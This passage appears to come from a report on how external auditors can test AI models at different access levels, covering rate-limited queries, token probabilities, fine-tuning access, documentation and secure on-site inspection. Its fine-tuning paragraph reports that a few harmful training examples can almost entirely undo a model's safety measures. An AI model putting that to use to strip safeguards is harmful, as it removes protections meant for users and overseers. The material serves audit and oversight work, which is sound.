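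Rate limits make this problem worse. At ten queries a minute, the 299,572 failure-free tests needed to support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure probability take three weeks. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the results mix two models and the bound may not hold for either.

### Between a chat window and full access

Token probabilities give a tester slightly more information than text alone. They can guide a search for failures, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that they can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. But it also reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities.

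A developer can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. An auditor can then fine-tune the model to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. This check matters most if the weights might leak or if customers can fine-tune the model themselves. The check shows what the model could do after more training, which may differ greatly from what users see today.

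Documentation helps an auditor decide what to test. If it shows that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, for instance, the auditor can test for that group's biases. The developer's own test results show which areas still need attention. With access to the training data, the auditor can also check things that are hard to determine through queries, such as whether the developer used copyrighted or illegal material.

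Casper and colleagues also describe ways to give auditors nearly full access without letting the weights leave the developer's servers. An auditor could run internal analyses through a special interface, or write a test on a mock model and have the developer run it on the real one. Auditors could also work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already work inside nuclear facilities. A special interface is hard to secure because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The researchers therefore suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone else rule on the objections.
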